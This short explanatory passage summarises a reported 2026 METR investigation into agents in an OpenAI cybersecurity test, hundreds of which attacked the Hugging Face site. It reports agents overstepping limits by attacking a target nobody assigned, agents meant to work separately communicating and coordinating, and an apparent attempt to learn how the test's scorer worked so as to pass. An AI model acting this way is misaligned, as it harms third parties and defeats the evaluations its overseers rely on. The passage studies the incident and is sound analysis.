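AI agents can also apply skills from an assigned task to a target that nobody assigned. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents through a cybersecurity test when hundreds of them attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked a small part of the relevant records and relied heavily on error-prone AI agents to analyse the rest, so the details are less certain than the overall picture. The attack still served the familiar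 aim of passing a test, and it used the kind of skill that the test was measuring. Because the case includes no comparison with other goals, it also can't show that the agents would have been equally capable of pursuing every other goal.
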